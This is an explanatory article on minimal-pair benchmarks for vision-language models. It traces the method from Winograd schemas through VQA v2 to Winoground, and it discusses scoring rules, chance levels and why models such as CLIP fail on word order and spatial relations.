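# Minimal-pair tests of vision-language models, from Winoground to spatial relations

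## What is a minimal pair, and why test models with one?

A minimal pair is two test items that differ in one controlled respect. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ by a single sound and have different meanings, such as "bat" and "pat". Linguists use such pairs to show that a sound difference matters in a language (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). Researchers who test AI systems borrowed the idea for a similar purpose. If a system reliably gets both items right, the difference between them must have played some part in its answers. If it gets only one right, that answer may have depended on something else.

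The method is now common in tests of vision-language models, which relate images and text. Most of these tests concern models that take images as input, which have two main designs. A dual encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and scores the match by how similar the lists are. Dual encoders remain central to image search, as *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) points out, because a search engine can compute the lists for its images in advance. A generative model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, as a chat assistant does when a user uploads a photograph.

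Text-to-image models instead take a written prompt and produce a picture, so a person or another program has to decide what the picture shows before the model can be scored. That is not always possible, so the automatic judge in *SpatialBench-UC* (2026), a benchmark for prompts about spatial layout, may abstain.

### One scene, four changes

A contrast pair is a minimal pair whose correct answers differ. An equivalence pair is two items that are worded differently but mean the same thing, so their correct answers agree. To illustrate both, suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the question is "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" The correct answer is yes. A test author can change this item in four ways.

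| Operation | Image | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location swap | Cup and plate trade places | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | No (flips) |
| Role reversal | Unchanged | Is the plate to the left of the cup? | No (flips) |
| Inverting the relation alone | Unchanged | Is the cup to the right of the plate? | No (flips) |
| Converse rewrite | Unchanged | Is the plate to the right of the cup? | Yes (stays) |

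The converse rewrite combines role reversal and inversion. Each flips the answer, so together they leave it unchanged. This assumes that both sentences use the same viewpoint, which they may not. The other three operations also need care, because an object can be neither left nor right of another. If the cup stood directly behind the plate, the answer to every question in the table could be no, and nothing would flip. So the pairs work as intended only when the objects are clearly side by side.

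*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) separates two abilities that a model needs to answer "Is X to the left or right of Y?" The model has to find where the objects are, and it has to keep track of which object the question is about and which is the reference point. A location swap targets the first ability and role reversal the second. A model that always reported the side on which the cup stands, whichever object the question was about, would pass every location swap with a question about the cup but fail every role reversal. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 model families. In most of the remaining errors, the models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about.

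Changing only the relation, for example from "left" to "right", tests whether the model's output depends on that word at all. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that generative models rarely changed their verdict on a statement when its relation was reversed, while contrastive encoders, the family that includes CLIP, were much more sensitive to the change.

The converse rewrite is harder than an ordinary paraphrase because the model has to swap the two objects and reverse the relation at once. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. After writing a true relation, such as "F is in front of K", they picked the wrong answer 2.4% of the time when the question restated that relation and 29.5% of the time when it used the converse, as in "Is K behind F?"

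The image is the output of a text-to-image model, so there is no input image to edit and the location swap can't be used. The other operations can still be applied to prompts. "A cup to the left of a plate" and "a plate to the right of a cup" describe the same layout, while "a plate to the left of a cup" describes the opposite one.

### What a constant answer scores

A model that always answers "left" without looking at the image most clearly shows the main reason for using contrast pairs. Suppose the model is tested on 50 location swaps, which make 100 photographs, and is asked of each photograph, "Is the cup to the left or to the right of the plate?" The correct answer is "left" for 50 photographs and "right" for the other 50.

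Each pair contains one "left" photograph and one "right" photograph, so a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one member of every pair wrong. Its item accuracy, the share of single items it answers correctly, is 50%, but its both-pass rate, the share of pairs in which both members are correct, is 0%. A model that tosses a coin for each photograph also has an expected item accuracy of 50%, but its expected both-pass rate is 25% (½ × ½). The two models can therefore be distinguished by both-pass rate but not by item accuracy.

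The same argument applies to words other than "left". Any rule that ignores the factor that changed must give the same answer to both members of the pair, and since the correct answers differ, at most one can be right. This holds whether the rule is a fixed answer, a guess from the wording of the question or a belief about where cups usually stand. The test author can therefore rule out a shortcut without knowing which one a model might use, and I think this is the best argument for the method.

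Some real models also give constant answers. Song and colleagues gave written descriptions of simple scenes to the language models underlying two versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model. These language models nearly always answered "left" or "above". They scored 50% on single questions and 0% on location swaps and role reversals.

Passing a minimal-pair test is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues say that sets of this kind have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal that a model gets a distinction wrong, but a finite number of altered items cannot confirm that it always gets it right. For example, the imaginary cup-reporting model would get full marks on a test made up only of location swaps about cups.

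A pair also rules out more explanations for a model's answer when its images differ in little besides the property being tested. Delisle and Perona measured the paired images in earlier benchmarks and found that 97% of pixels differed on average, so a model might match captions to images using unrelated differences. They built pairs by making a single edit to a scene, which changed about 8% of pixels. All 22 dual encoders they tested scored at or below chance on these pairs, although the same models do well on earlier benchmarks.

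### What agreement can and cannot show

Scoring single answers requires an answer key, so someone has to record what each image shows. An equivalence pair can reveal an error without one. If a model answers yes to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" and no to "Is the plate to the right of the cup?", it has contradicted itself, and you can tell without seeing the photograph. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) reports that the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" when asked whether a scene had more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road, but chose "greater" when asked whether the number of people was "greater" or "less" than the number of cars.

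At least one of those answers is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) criticizes consistency checks in general because they detect disagreement between related answers but don't locate or explain the fault.

A more serious limitation is that a model's answers can be consistent but wrong. A model that answers yes to everything always gives the same answer to a question and its converse rewrite. If the correct answer is yes for half of the pairs, the model has 100% agreement but gets both members right in only 50% of pairs. More generally, a model that ignores both the order of the objects and the relation word will give both questions the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Correct answers are always consistent, so *Seeking in Space* (2026) treats inconsistency as a symptom of error rather than a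 separate failure.

Counting how often a model's answer flips on contrast pairs has a similar flaw. It doesn't require an answer key either, as long as the author knows that the answer must change, but a model that always confuses left with right will flip every time and be wrong every time. A both-pass rate avoids this problem by requiring two correct answers. It also makes sense to use contrast pairs and equivalence pairs together, because a model that always gives the same answer will pass every equivalence pair but fail every contrast pair.

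### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Papers in this area often call the altered member of a pair a counterfactual, meaning that it differs from the original in only one factor. The model receives the altered image or question, so it does not have to imagine the change. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs in which an edit to the image changes a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal, while the question stays the same. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

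Other benchmarks use the word for a different task, in which the model has to work out what would be true if the scene were different. In *CoSIM* (2022), the model gets an image, a question with its answer and a written description of a change, and has to predict the new answer. *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) adds suppositions like the one in its title to questions about images. In *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the model has to imagine moving or rotating an object in a room, and none of the photographs it receives shows the correct answer. A model could fail such a task by misreading the scene or by failing to carry out the imagined change, whereas a minimal pair only requires it to read the scene.

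### Where the method came from

These tests descend directly from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a text-only test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010, named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that, as in the constant-answer example, any clue that does not depend on the changed word points the same way in both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them. A rule such as "choose the noun mentioned last" is therefore right exactly 50% of the time.

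The organisers ran the challenge as a contest once, in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best of four entries scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun problems, and that none reached the second round. By the end of 2019, language models had passed 90% on the standard collection of schemas. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas does not show common sense after all.

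Part of the problem was the scoring. The original plan was to show a program only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and later evaluations scored each sentence separately. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a point only when a model got both sentences right, which lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa-large, a strong model, fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. As a control, they also showed the model only a fragment, such as "because it is too large", which doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer. On a subset of schemas that earlier researchers had screened for easy word associations, the model still got 59.9% of single fragments right, but it scored exactly at chance, 25.0%, when scored by pairs.

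Researchers working on questions about images arrived at pairs separately, because models were doing suspiciously well without using the images. In the first version of VQA, a popular set of questions about photographs, a program could get 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a" right by always answering yes. *Yin and Yang* (2015) took yes/no questions about clip-art scenes and added a closely related scene with the opposite answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, extended this to photographs and to all types of question, creating the dataset known as VQA v2. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that changed the answer. A model that reads only the question must get at least one of the two wrong. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, trained on the original data, dropped from 60.4% to 54.2% on the balanced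 set. The pairs were loosely controlled by later standards, because workers chose existing photographs instead of editing them, and for about 9% of questions the new image turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

Hudson and Manning (2019) introduced equivalence pairs to the field on a large scale with *GQA*, a dataset of 22 million questions that a program generated from structured descriptions of photographs. The descriptions made it possible to compute which answers follow from which. For example, if there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, the answer to the converse rewrite, "Is the plate to the right of the apple?", must be yes. Their consistency score is a model's accuracy on the questions whose answers follow from those it answered correctly. The best model scored 81.6%, against 98.4% for people. The score requires an answer key because it starts from correct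 answers, and unlike simple agreement, it gives no credit for matching wrong answers.

Gardner and colleagues turned the contrast pair into a general recipe in 2020. They proposed that the authors of a dataset take some of its test items and make small changes that usually alter the correct answer, so that each original sits in a small "contrast set" of near neighbours. This is almost the opposite of an adversarial example, where an attacker alters the input so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. They tried the recipe on ten datasets, including NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The model LXMERT got 76.4% of the original test items right and 61.1% of the altered ones, but it got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. (A set had about three items including the original, so guessing would pass roughly one in eight.)

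Two years later, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) extended Levesque's twin sentences to images in *Winoground*. Each group in the test has two captions that use the same words in a different order, and two photographs to match them to. The researchers cited Elazar and colleagues' results as their reason for scoring each group as a whole.

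## What did Winoground measure, and what did its results show?

In one Winoground group, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Both photographs show a mug and some grass, so a model can't match them to their captions by detecting the objects alone. Thrush and colleagues designed the test to rule out this shortcut. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, has to give both captions the same score.

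### How the experts built the groups

Four people with experience in computational linguistics and vision-and-language research made Winoground by hand. They wrote the captions together and searched the Getty Images library for photographs to match. In each group of two captions and two images, the captions had to contain the same words, or the same parts of words, in a different order, and the annotator had to prefer the two correct pairings to the two incorrect ones. The final test has 400 groups, with 800 captions and 800 images.

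The second condition leaves room for ambiguity, because each caption only has to fit its own photograph better than it fits the other one, and may be true of both.

The experts also tagged every group according to what changes places in the captions.

| What changes places | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | "there is a mug in some grass" / "there is some grass in a mug" |
| Relation | 233 | "a person sits and a dog stands" / "a person stands and a dog sits" |
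| Both | 26 | "it's a truck fire" / "it's a fire truck" |

Object swaps move noun phrases, while relation swaps move verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions. The "both" tag covers captions with one swap of each kind, and single swaps that change a word's part of speech. Relation swaps can involve colors ("painting the white wall red") and sizes as well as positions, so the score on them does not measure spatial understanding specifically.

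Other tags describe the images. In 41 groups the model has to interpret a symbolic depiction, such as a child's drawing, and in 24 the right match depends on an idiom or on which reading of a caption is more natural. In another 31 groups, both photographs come from the same photo series, so they usually show the same people with a similar background and lighting. These are the closest Winoground comes to minimal pairs of images. In the other groups, only the captions are tightly controlled, because the experts looked for existing pictures instead of editing one.

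### Text score, image score and group score

The models in the 2022 study give a number for how well a caption fits an image. Call this number s(C, I). In each group, caption C0 belongs with image I0, and caption C1 with image I1. The group then gets a 1 or a 0 on each of three scores:

- Text score: 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) for image I0 and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1) for image I1, otherwise 0.
- Image score: 1 if s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) for caption C0 and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0) for caption C1, otherwise 0.
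- Group score: 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1, otherwise 0.

The text score keeps the image fixed and compares captions, and the image score keeps the caption fixed and compares images. The correct pairing only has to score higher than the incorrect one, by any margin. A model's overall result on each score is the percentage of groups in which it gets a 1. In a group about plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants, only the large version of ViLLA paired everything correctly, and its margin was 0.00013.

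Suppose that a model gives these four scores to a group:

| | Image I0 | Image I1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption C0 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Caption C1 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The text score compares the numbers in each column. The correct caption scores higher for both images, by 0.31 to 0.29 for I0 and by 0.35 to 0.33 for I1, so the group passes the text score. The image score compares the numbers in each row. I1 scores higher than I0 for both captions, by 0.35 to 0.29 for C1, which is correct, and by 0.33 to 0.31 for C0, which is wrong. The group therefore fails both the image score and the group score, which requires passing the other two.

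The model in this example isn't blind to word order, since the correct caption beats the wrong one by 0.02 on both images. But I1 also gets 0.04 more than I0 for reasons that have nothing to do with which caption fits. This bonus cancels out when the model compares two captions for the same image. When it compares two images, the bonus counts, and it is larger than the 0.02 that the model gives for a correct match. (A later score called GroupMatch would pass this group, because the correct pairings have the higher total, 0.66 against 0.62.)

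### The results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of 12 models. The table gives some of their results, in percent. "Chance" is the expected result for a model that gives random scores.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (image-text matching version) | 32.25 | 20.5 | 14.25 |
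| UNITER (large) | 38 | 14 | 10.5 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7 | 4 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

No model beat chance on the image score or the group score. Nine models beat chance on the text score, one of them by a single group. VinVL had the best group score, 14.5%, or 58 of 400 groups, one more than FLAVA. VinVL's 95% confidence interval is 6.65% to 22.35%, so the data don't show that it was worse than random guessing. CLIP's interval, 4.56% to 11.44%, is clearly below chance.

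A model with a consistent bias can do worse than chance. A model that always picks the same image in a group, as in the example above, has the constant-answer problem with images instead of words. Its image score is 0%, whereas random scores would give 25%.

All 19 models had a lower image score than text score, usually by a wide margin, while people scored almost the same on both. Thrush and colleagues did not determine why. They noted that earlier studies had also found models better at choosing captions than at choosing images, and suggested that text encoders might be stronger or that text might have different biases. Another plausible reason is that a model may score one image higher than the other with any caption. This bias can lower the image score, which compares two images for the same caption, but it cancels out in the text score, which compares two captions for the same image.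 A similar bias toward one caption is less likely because both captions use the same words, while two stock photographs can differ in many ways.

Models did worst on the groups whose two photographs came from the same series. Twelve of the 19 models had a group score of 0% on these, while people scored 91.3%. The published tag counts list 31 such groups, but the percentages are consistent only with 23, so each group counts for about 4.35 points. Six models got one group right and VinVL got three, while random scoring would get about four right. CLIP's text score also fell, from 30.75% overall to 8.7%, so it usually failed to choose the right caption for both photographs.

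Thrush and colleagues suggested that the models' image encoders might be too weak to tell such similar photographs apart, leaving the models to rely on a general preference for one caption or image. If so, the failures on these groups came mainly from poor vision, and the models might have failed even with a perfect grasp of word order.

The models did worse on longer captions, but people did not. VinVL got 17.47% of groups right when the captions had one main predicate, as in "water is in a bottle", and 6.48% when they had two, as in "left is blue and right is red". People's score rose from 82.53% to 93.52%. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found that the average text score of four CLIP-type models also fell, from 47.2% for captions of up to five words to 18.5% for captions of more than ten.

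CLIP matched people on one type of group, the 26 with the "both" tag, where its text score was 80.77% and theirs was 76.92%. These captions are among the shortest in the test, and their words often change meaning when reordered, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". A model might tell those two apart because "watching" and "watch" suggest different pictures, without processing how the words fit together.

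Models have since scored much higher, but these figures still matter because much of the later work on paired tests started as an attempt to explain them.

### How the researchers measured human performance

The experts who wrote the groups would score 100% by definition, so Thrush and colleagues wanted a more conservative estimate of human performance. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and screened them with ten practice questions. Like the models, the workers saw one image and one caption at a time. They answered yes or no to "Does the caption match the image?"

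At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 possible pairings. The researchers used the share who said yes as s(C, I), so a pairing that nine out of ten workers accepted scored 0.9, and then applied the same three formulas. The human group score of 85.5% therefore describes the combined vote of ten or more people. A single person might do worse, because yes-or-no answers can only score 1 or 0, which makes ties likely, and a tie counts as a failure.

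Even the combined vote can tie. In one group, the captions are "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" and "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". The first is meant for a photograph of a child holding the glass at their side, and the second for one of a child looking through it. The workers judged that the second caption suited the second photograph better, but all ten accepted the first caption for both photographs, which is reasonable, since both children have a magnifying glass.

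The first caption got 1 with both photographs, so the group failed on every score. The image score requires the first caption to score higher with its own photograph than with the other. The text score requires the second caption to score higher than the first on the second photograph, which was impossible because 1 is the maximum. Across all groups that depend on this sort of preference or on idioms, the human group score was only 41.18%. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see both images and both captions together.

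### What else made the groups difficult?

A low score on Winoground shows that a model has trouble with word order only if word order is what makes the groups hard. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Why is Winoground Hard?* by going through all 400 groups. One of them took notes on every group and tagged its difficulties, and the others verified the tags and discussed disagreements. A group could get several tags. The table shows how many groups got each tag and how CLIP did on them.

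| Tag | Groups | What it means | CLIP text / image / group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | The swapped words belong to a compound or idiom, or change meaning, as in "shedding its leaves" / "leaves its shedding" | 76.67 / 36.67 / 33.33 |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | At least one caption fits both images, or fits neither quite right | 30.43 / 15.22 / 13.04 |
| Visually difficult | 38 | A detail that decides the match is small, blurry or hard to see | 15.79 / 0 / 0 |
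| Unusual image | 56 | At least one image is unrealistic or very unusual, such as a sad lollipop | 25 / 8.93 / 5.36 |
| Unusual text | 50 | A caption is awkward, ungrammatical or oddly written | 30 / 16 / 10 |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The match requires common sense or knowledge, such as inferring from steam which cup was filled last | 24.36 / 7.69 / 3.85 |
| No tag | 171 | None of the above | 30.41 / 11.11 / 8.19 |

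More than half of the groups therefore involve some difficulty besides word order, or don't really test it. This makes the overall score hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the score is so low. CLIP's group score on the 171 untagged groups was 8.19%, about the same as on the whole test, where it scored 8% in the original study and 9.5% when Diwan and colleagues reran it. If the tagged groups were causing the low score, CLIP should have scored higher without them.

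CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the non-compositional groups, where the captions have similar words but describe different things. UNITER's image and group scores also beat chance only on these groups. Diwan and colleagues concluded that, for CLIP at least, the main difficulty was in how the same parts combine into different meanings. They recommended reporting results separately for each tag, and some later researchers have done so. For example, *MASS* (2025), which presents a method for reducing language bias in image-text matching, treats the untagged groups as the cleanest test and reports that most of the method's improvement came from them.

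Each tag covers few groups, so small differences in score between tags mean little. CLIP scored 0% on the 38 visually difficult groups, but a model with its overall score would be expected to get only three or four of them right. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the images in some of these groups, such as one that depends on the eye color of two people, may not contain enough visible detail at the resolution the models use. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that Winoground's 400 cases, spread over many linguistic phenomena, are too few for reliable conclusions about any one of them.

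#### Groups that a perfect judge could fail

The 46 ambiguously correct groups are a problem for the test because a caption in them can be true of both photographs. In one group, "the person with the kids is sitting" is true of both photographs, while "the person is sitting with the kids" is true of only one.

A judge who sees one image and one caption at a time, and correctly answers 1 if the caption is true and 0 if it is false, can still fail a Winoground item. This happens when the first caption is true of both images and the second is true only of its own. The judge fails the image score because the first caption gets a 1 for both images, and the text score because both captions get a 1 for the second image. The judge therefore fails the group score too, despite four correct answers. With both images and both captions in view, the same judge could work out the intended pairing by elimination.

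If this judge failed all 46 groups and passed the rest, the group score would be 88.5%, not far above the crowd workers' 85.5%. So their score probably understates how well people can do the matching task.

Diwan and colleagues also point out that these groups require models to rank captions that all fit an image, while their training teaches them to separate captions that fit from captions that don't. Models have an advantage over the perfect judge, because their graded scores can favor one true caption over another. CLIP did slightly better on ambiguously correct groups than on the test as a whole, so ambiguity doesn't explain its low score either.

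The tags may not cover every doubtful caption. *DevBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares vision-language models with human language learners, identified the Winoground items on which models' and people's responses differed most. Several of the top five had captions that people could reasonably dispute. In the photograph for "a person sits and a dog stands", the dog is in mid-leap. In another, the "blue top" could be seen as grey.

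### Do models ignore word order, or fail to connect it to the image?

Thrush and colleagues linked their test to earlier research on text-only language models, which had found that these models learn surprisingly well from sentences with scrambled words. This suggested that a model mostly tracks which words occur together and only appears to understand their order. Diwan and colleagues took this as the original explanation for the Winoground results and tested it with three sets of experiments on CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT. They concluded that the main difficulty is probably in fusing image and text, meaning that the models can tell the captions apart but can't connect the difference to what the images show.

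#### The retrieval test

They first made the task easier. For each caption, a model had to search all 800 images instead of choosing between two, but it got credit if the correct image was anywhere in its top one, two, five or ten. They also tested the reverse, with the model searching for the caption that matched each image. A model that ignores word order can still score well when the top two results count, because it can return both images from the right pair.

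CLIP ranked the correct image in its top ten 81.3% of the time, UNITER 55.3% and LXMERT 26.5%. LXMERT's problem was more basic than word order, since it usually couldn't find the right group. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference. LXMERT was trained on about 180,000 different images, UNITER on about 4.2 million and CLIP on 400 million.

CLIP's result looks more like a problem with telling the members of a group apart. The correct image was in its top two 54.4% of the time and in first place 32.9% of the time. When the correct image made the top two, it therefore came first in about 60% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. This fits a model that ignores word order, but it would also fit one that encodes the order correctly and can't use it to choose an image.

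#### The probes

Diwan and colleagues next checked whether a little training on the task would help. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations to find out what information those representations contain. UNITER and LXMERT produce a combined representation of an image and a caption. The probes received two of these at a time and had to pick the better match. The researchers trained the probes on 300 groups and tested them on the other 100, repeating this 11 times. As a control, they also trained probes on data with the labels flipped for half of the groups.

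The probes for LXMERT scored between 48.5% and 54.5%, and those for UNITER between 52.2% and 59.5%, while guessing would score 50%. The control probes sometimes did just as well. This suggests that the combined representations don't contain the information needed for the task, but 300 groups is a small training set, and Diwan and colleagues accept that a different probe might have found that information.

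#### The caption variants

The last experiments bear most directly on word order. Diwan and colleagues used software to rewrite each caption in many ways, turning "a human viewing a cat on a screen" into "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", for example. They then tested whether a straight boundary could separate a model's internal representations of all the variants of one caption from those of all the variants of its twin. If it could, the representations must encode more than the words the two captions share.

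For LXMERT, a perfect boundary existed 81.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% when the researchers divided the variants at random. For UNITER, the figures were 84.7% and 19.0%. For CLIP, a perfect boundary existed only 3.5% of the time. A more flexible probe, tested on groups it was not trained on, beat chance by about ten percentage points on CLIP's text representations, so they seemed to encode some of the distinction in a less accessible form.

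Finally, they gave the models the variants to work with. They replaced each caption's score with a weighted average of its original score and the mean or the maximum of its variants' scores. If the overlap in wording had been the obstacle, this should have helped, because the variants no longer used identical words. It barely did:

| | Group score, original captions (%) | Group score with variants (%) |
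|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| UNITER | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| LXMERT | 2.75 | 3.25 |

Even these gains are inflated, because the researchers chose the weights that gave the highest group score on the same 400 groups they tested on. But some of the variants were poor paraphrases, which could have reduced the benefit. One changed the cat on the screen to a lion, and another changed it to "a device".

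#### How strong is the case for fusion?

The experiments suggest that LXMERT and UNITER can tell the captions apart, but they don't establish that fusion is the problem. Diwan and colleagues reached that conclusion by elimination, and they eliminated only one of the alternatives. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models could distinguish the images. The results on photographs from one series give some reason to think that vision was part of the problem.

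The case is weakest for CLIP, because there is little evidence that its text encoder preserves the distinction. Kamath and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct each caption from the list of numbers that CLIP's text encoder produces for it. For the larger of two CLIP models, the reconstruction was exactly right for 28.5% of captions, compared with 92.9% for an encoder they had trained for the purpose. So a single list can hold the information, but CLIP's often doesn't. Across four encoders of the CLIP type, the reconstruction was exact for 15.8% of captions in which word order matters more and 34% of those in which it matters less.

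They also linked these losses to errors in matching images with captions. On a new set of image pairs whose captions differ in one word, the larger CLIP model failed the text score 83% of the time when either caption was reconstructed incorrectly, and 47% of the time when both were reconstructed correctly. Since the model often failed even when the information in the captions was preserved, something must also go wrong in the image encoder or in the comparison between image and caption.

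Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested why models might not use word order even if they could. CLIP and many similar models are trained to pick an image's caption out of a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If the caption says that a horse is eating grass, few others in the batch will mention both a horse and grass, so a model can usually find the right one from the objects alone and has little need to learn which is eating the other. To test this, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search datasets and found that most models lost little accuracy.

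Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) supplied some of the missing evidence about images in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They tested how well CLIP links colors to objects, using computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colors swapped 58% of the time, close to chance. But a simple probe identified a given object's color with 96% accuracy from the image representation alone, and with 100% accuracy from the text representation alone.

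High probe accuracy is not conclusive by itself. When Koishigarina and colleagues deliberately trained a text encoder to ignore which color went with which object, a probe still reached 85%. In a second, more convincing experiment, they left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained only a linear transformation, a single matrix that adjusts the text representation before the comparison. Accuracy on the caption choice rose from 58% to 95%. The information must have been in both the image and text representations, but CLIP's way of comparing them did not use it. This is close to what Diwan and colleagues had proposed, although CLIP only measures how similar the two representations are, whereas UNITER fuses image and text.

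A model can behave as if it ignored word order either because its encoders lose the order or because they keep it in a form that the comparison doesn't pick up. Which explanation applies may depend on what the words describe. The second has good support for colors, but the first looks stronger for left and right. Kamath and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from the larger CLIP model's text representation. They recovered 81.8% of captions about one object with an adjective, but only 4.4% of captions that placed one object to the left or right of another. Captions with two objects are harder to reconstruct exactly in any case, but the figure was 37.2% for those with two objects and a verb, such as "a cat chasing a dog".

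## How should a group of two images and two captions be scored?

In 2022, CLIP got 8% of Winoground's groups right, about half of what a model that gave random scores would get. A score that low suggests a systematic bias, and how much a bias lowers the score depends on the scoring rule. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) proposed a different rule in *Test-Time Matching*. Under it, models similar to CLIP get 60% or more, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appears to beat people. To judge these results, it helps to know what a model that guesses would score under each rule.

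### What a guessing model scores

Suppose a model gives each of the four pairings in a group an independent random number, with no ties. All 24 possible rankings of the pairings are then equally likely. The group score requires both correct pairings to rank above both wrong ones. The two correct pairings can be in either order, as can the two wrong ones, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 rankings meet the requirement. The chance level is therefore 1/6, or 16.67%, as Thrush and colleagues report.

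The text score and the image score each depend on two separate comparisons, so chance is ½ × ½ = 25% for each. Both scores use the same four numbers, so passing one makes passing the other more likely. A randomly scored group that passes the text score has a 2/3 chance of also passing the image score. Chance for the group score is therefore higher than the 6.25% you would get by multiplying the two 25% figures.

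This mistake can make a below-chance score look better than chance. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives chance as 25%, 25% and 6.3%. CLIP's group score in that study is 9%, which is above 6.3% but well below the correct chance level of 16.67%.

If the model can only answer yes or no to each pairing, chance is 6.25% for the text, image and group scores. Ties count as failures, so passing any of the three requires a yes to both correct pairings and a no to both wrong ones. Random guessing with equal odds produces those four answers 1/16 of the time. Chance is even lower for a model biased toward one answer. If it answers yes at random 90% of the time, it passes only 0.8% of groups.

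### GroupMatch

There are only two ways to assign two captions to two images one to one. Zhu and colleagues' score, GroupMatch, adds up the two similarity scores in each assignment and gives the group a 1 if the correct assignment has the higher total:

s(C0, I0) + s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1) + s(C1, I0)

For two images and two captions, GroupMatch requires s11 + s22 > s12 + s21, where s11 and s22 are the scores of the correct pairs. A guessing model is equally likely to favor either assignment, so chance is 50%. The relative gap between the two rules widens with larger groups. With three images and three captions, chance is 1/6 for GroupMatch and 1/60 for the group score.

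The main advantage of GroupMatch is that it cancels a general preference for one image or caption. Suppose that a model's score for a pairing is the sum of three parts:

- how well this caption fits this image
- a bonus that the caption gets with any image
- a bonus that the image gets with any caption

Each assignment uses both captions and both images exactly once, so both totals contain the same bonuses and only the fit can make a difference. The text score cancels the image bonuses but not the caption bonuses, and the image score does the opposite. The group score requires both, so either kind of bonus can make a group fail. (The cancellation is only exact if the bonuses are simply added. If a model also reacts more strongly to every caption when it sees a particular image, some of the bias remains.)

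A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, still does no better than chance on GroupMatch. It gives both captions the same score with any given image, so the correct and swapped pairings have equal totals. The totals are also equal for a model that ignores the images. If small random differences break the ties, either model gets 50% on average, so a result reliably above 50% means that the model's scores depend on how the caption and the image go together.

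Any group that passes the text score or the image score also passes GroupMatch, because adding the two comparisons in either score gives the inequality above.

### SimpleMatch and Test-Time Matching

Zhu and colleagues also describe SimpleMatch, a way to turn success on GroupMatch into success on the ordinary group score. The model scores the four pairings in a group, and the assignment with the higher total becomes its answer. The researchers then train the model on that answer until it scores the chosen pairings above the others. This training doesn't require an answer key, and afterward the model passes the group on the ordinary score whenever the chosen assignment is correct.

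Since the last step can't change which assignments are correct, Zhu and colleagues report GroupMatch as the SimpleMatch result. The large jumps in the table below therefore come from scoring the same model with two different rules. SigLIP is a dual encoder similar to CLIP. The columns headed "corrected" give each result on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score, so a negative number means worse than chance.

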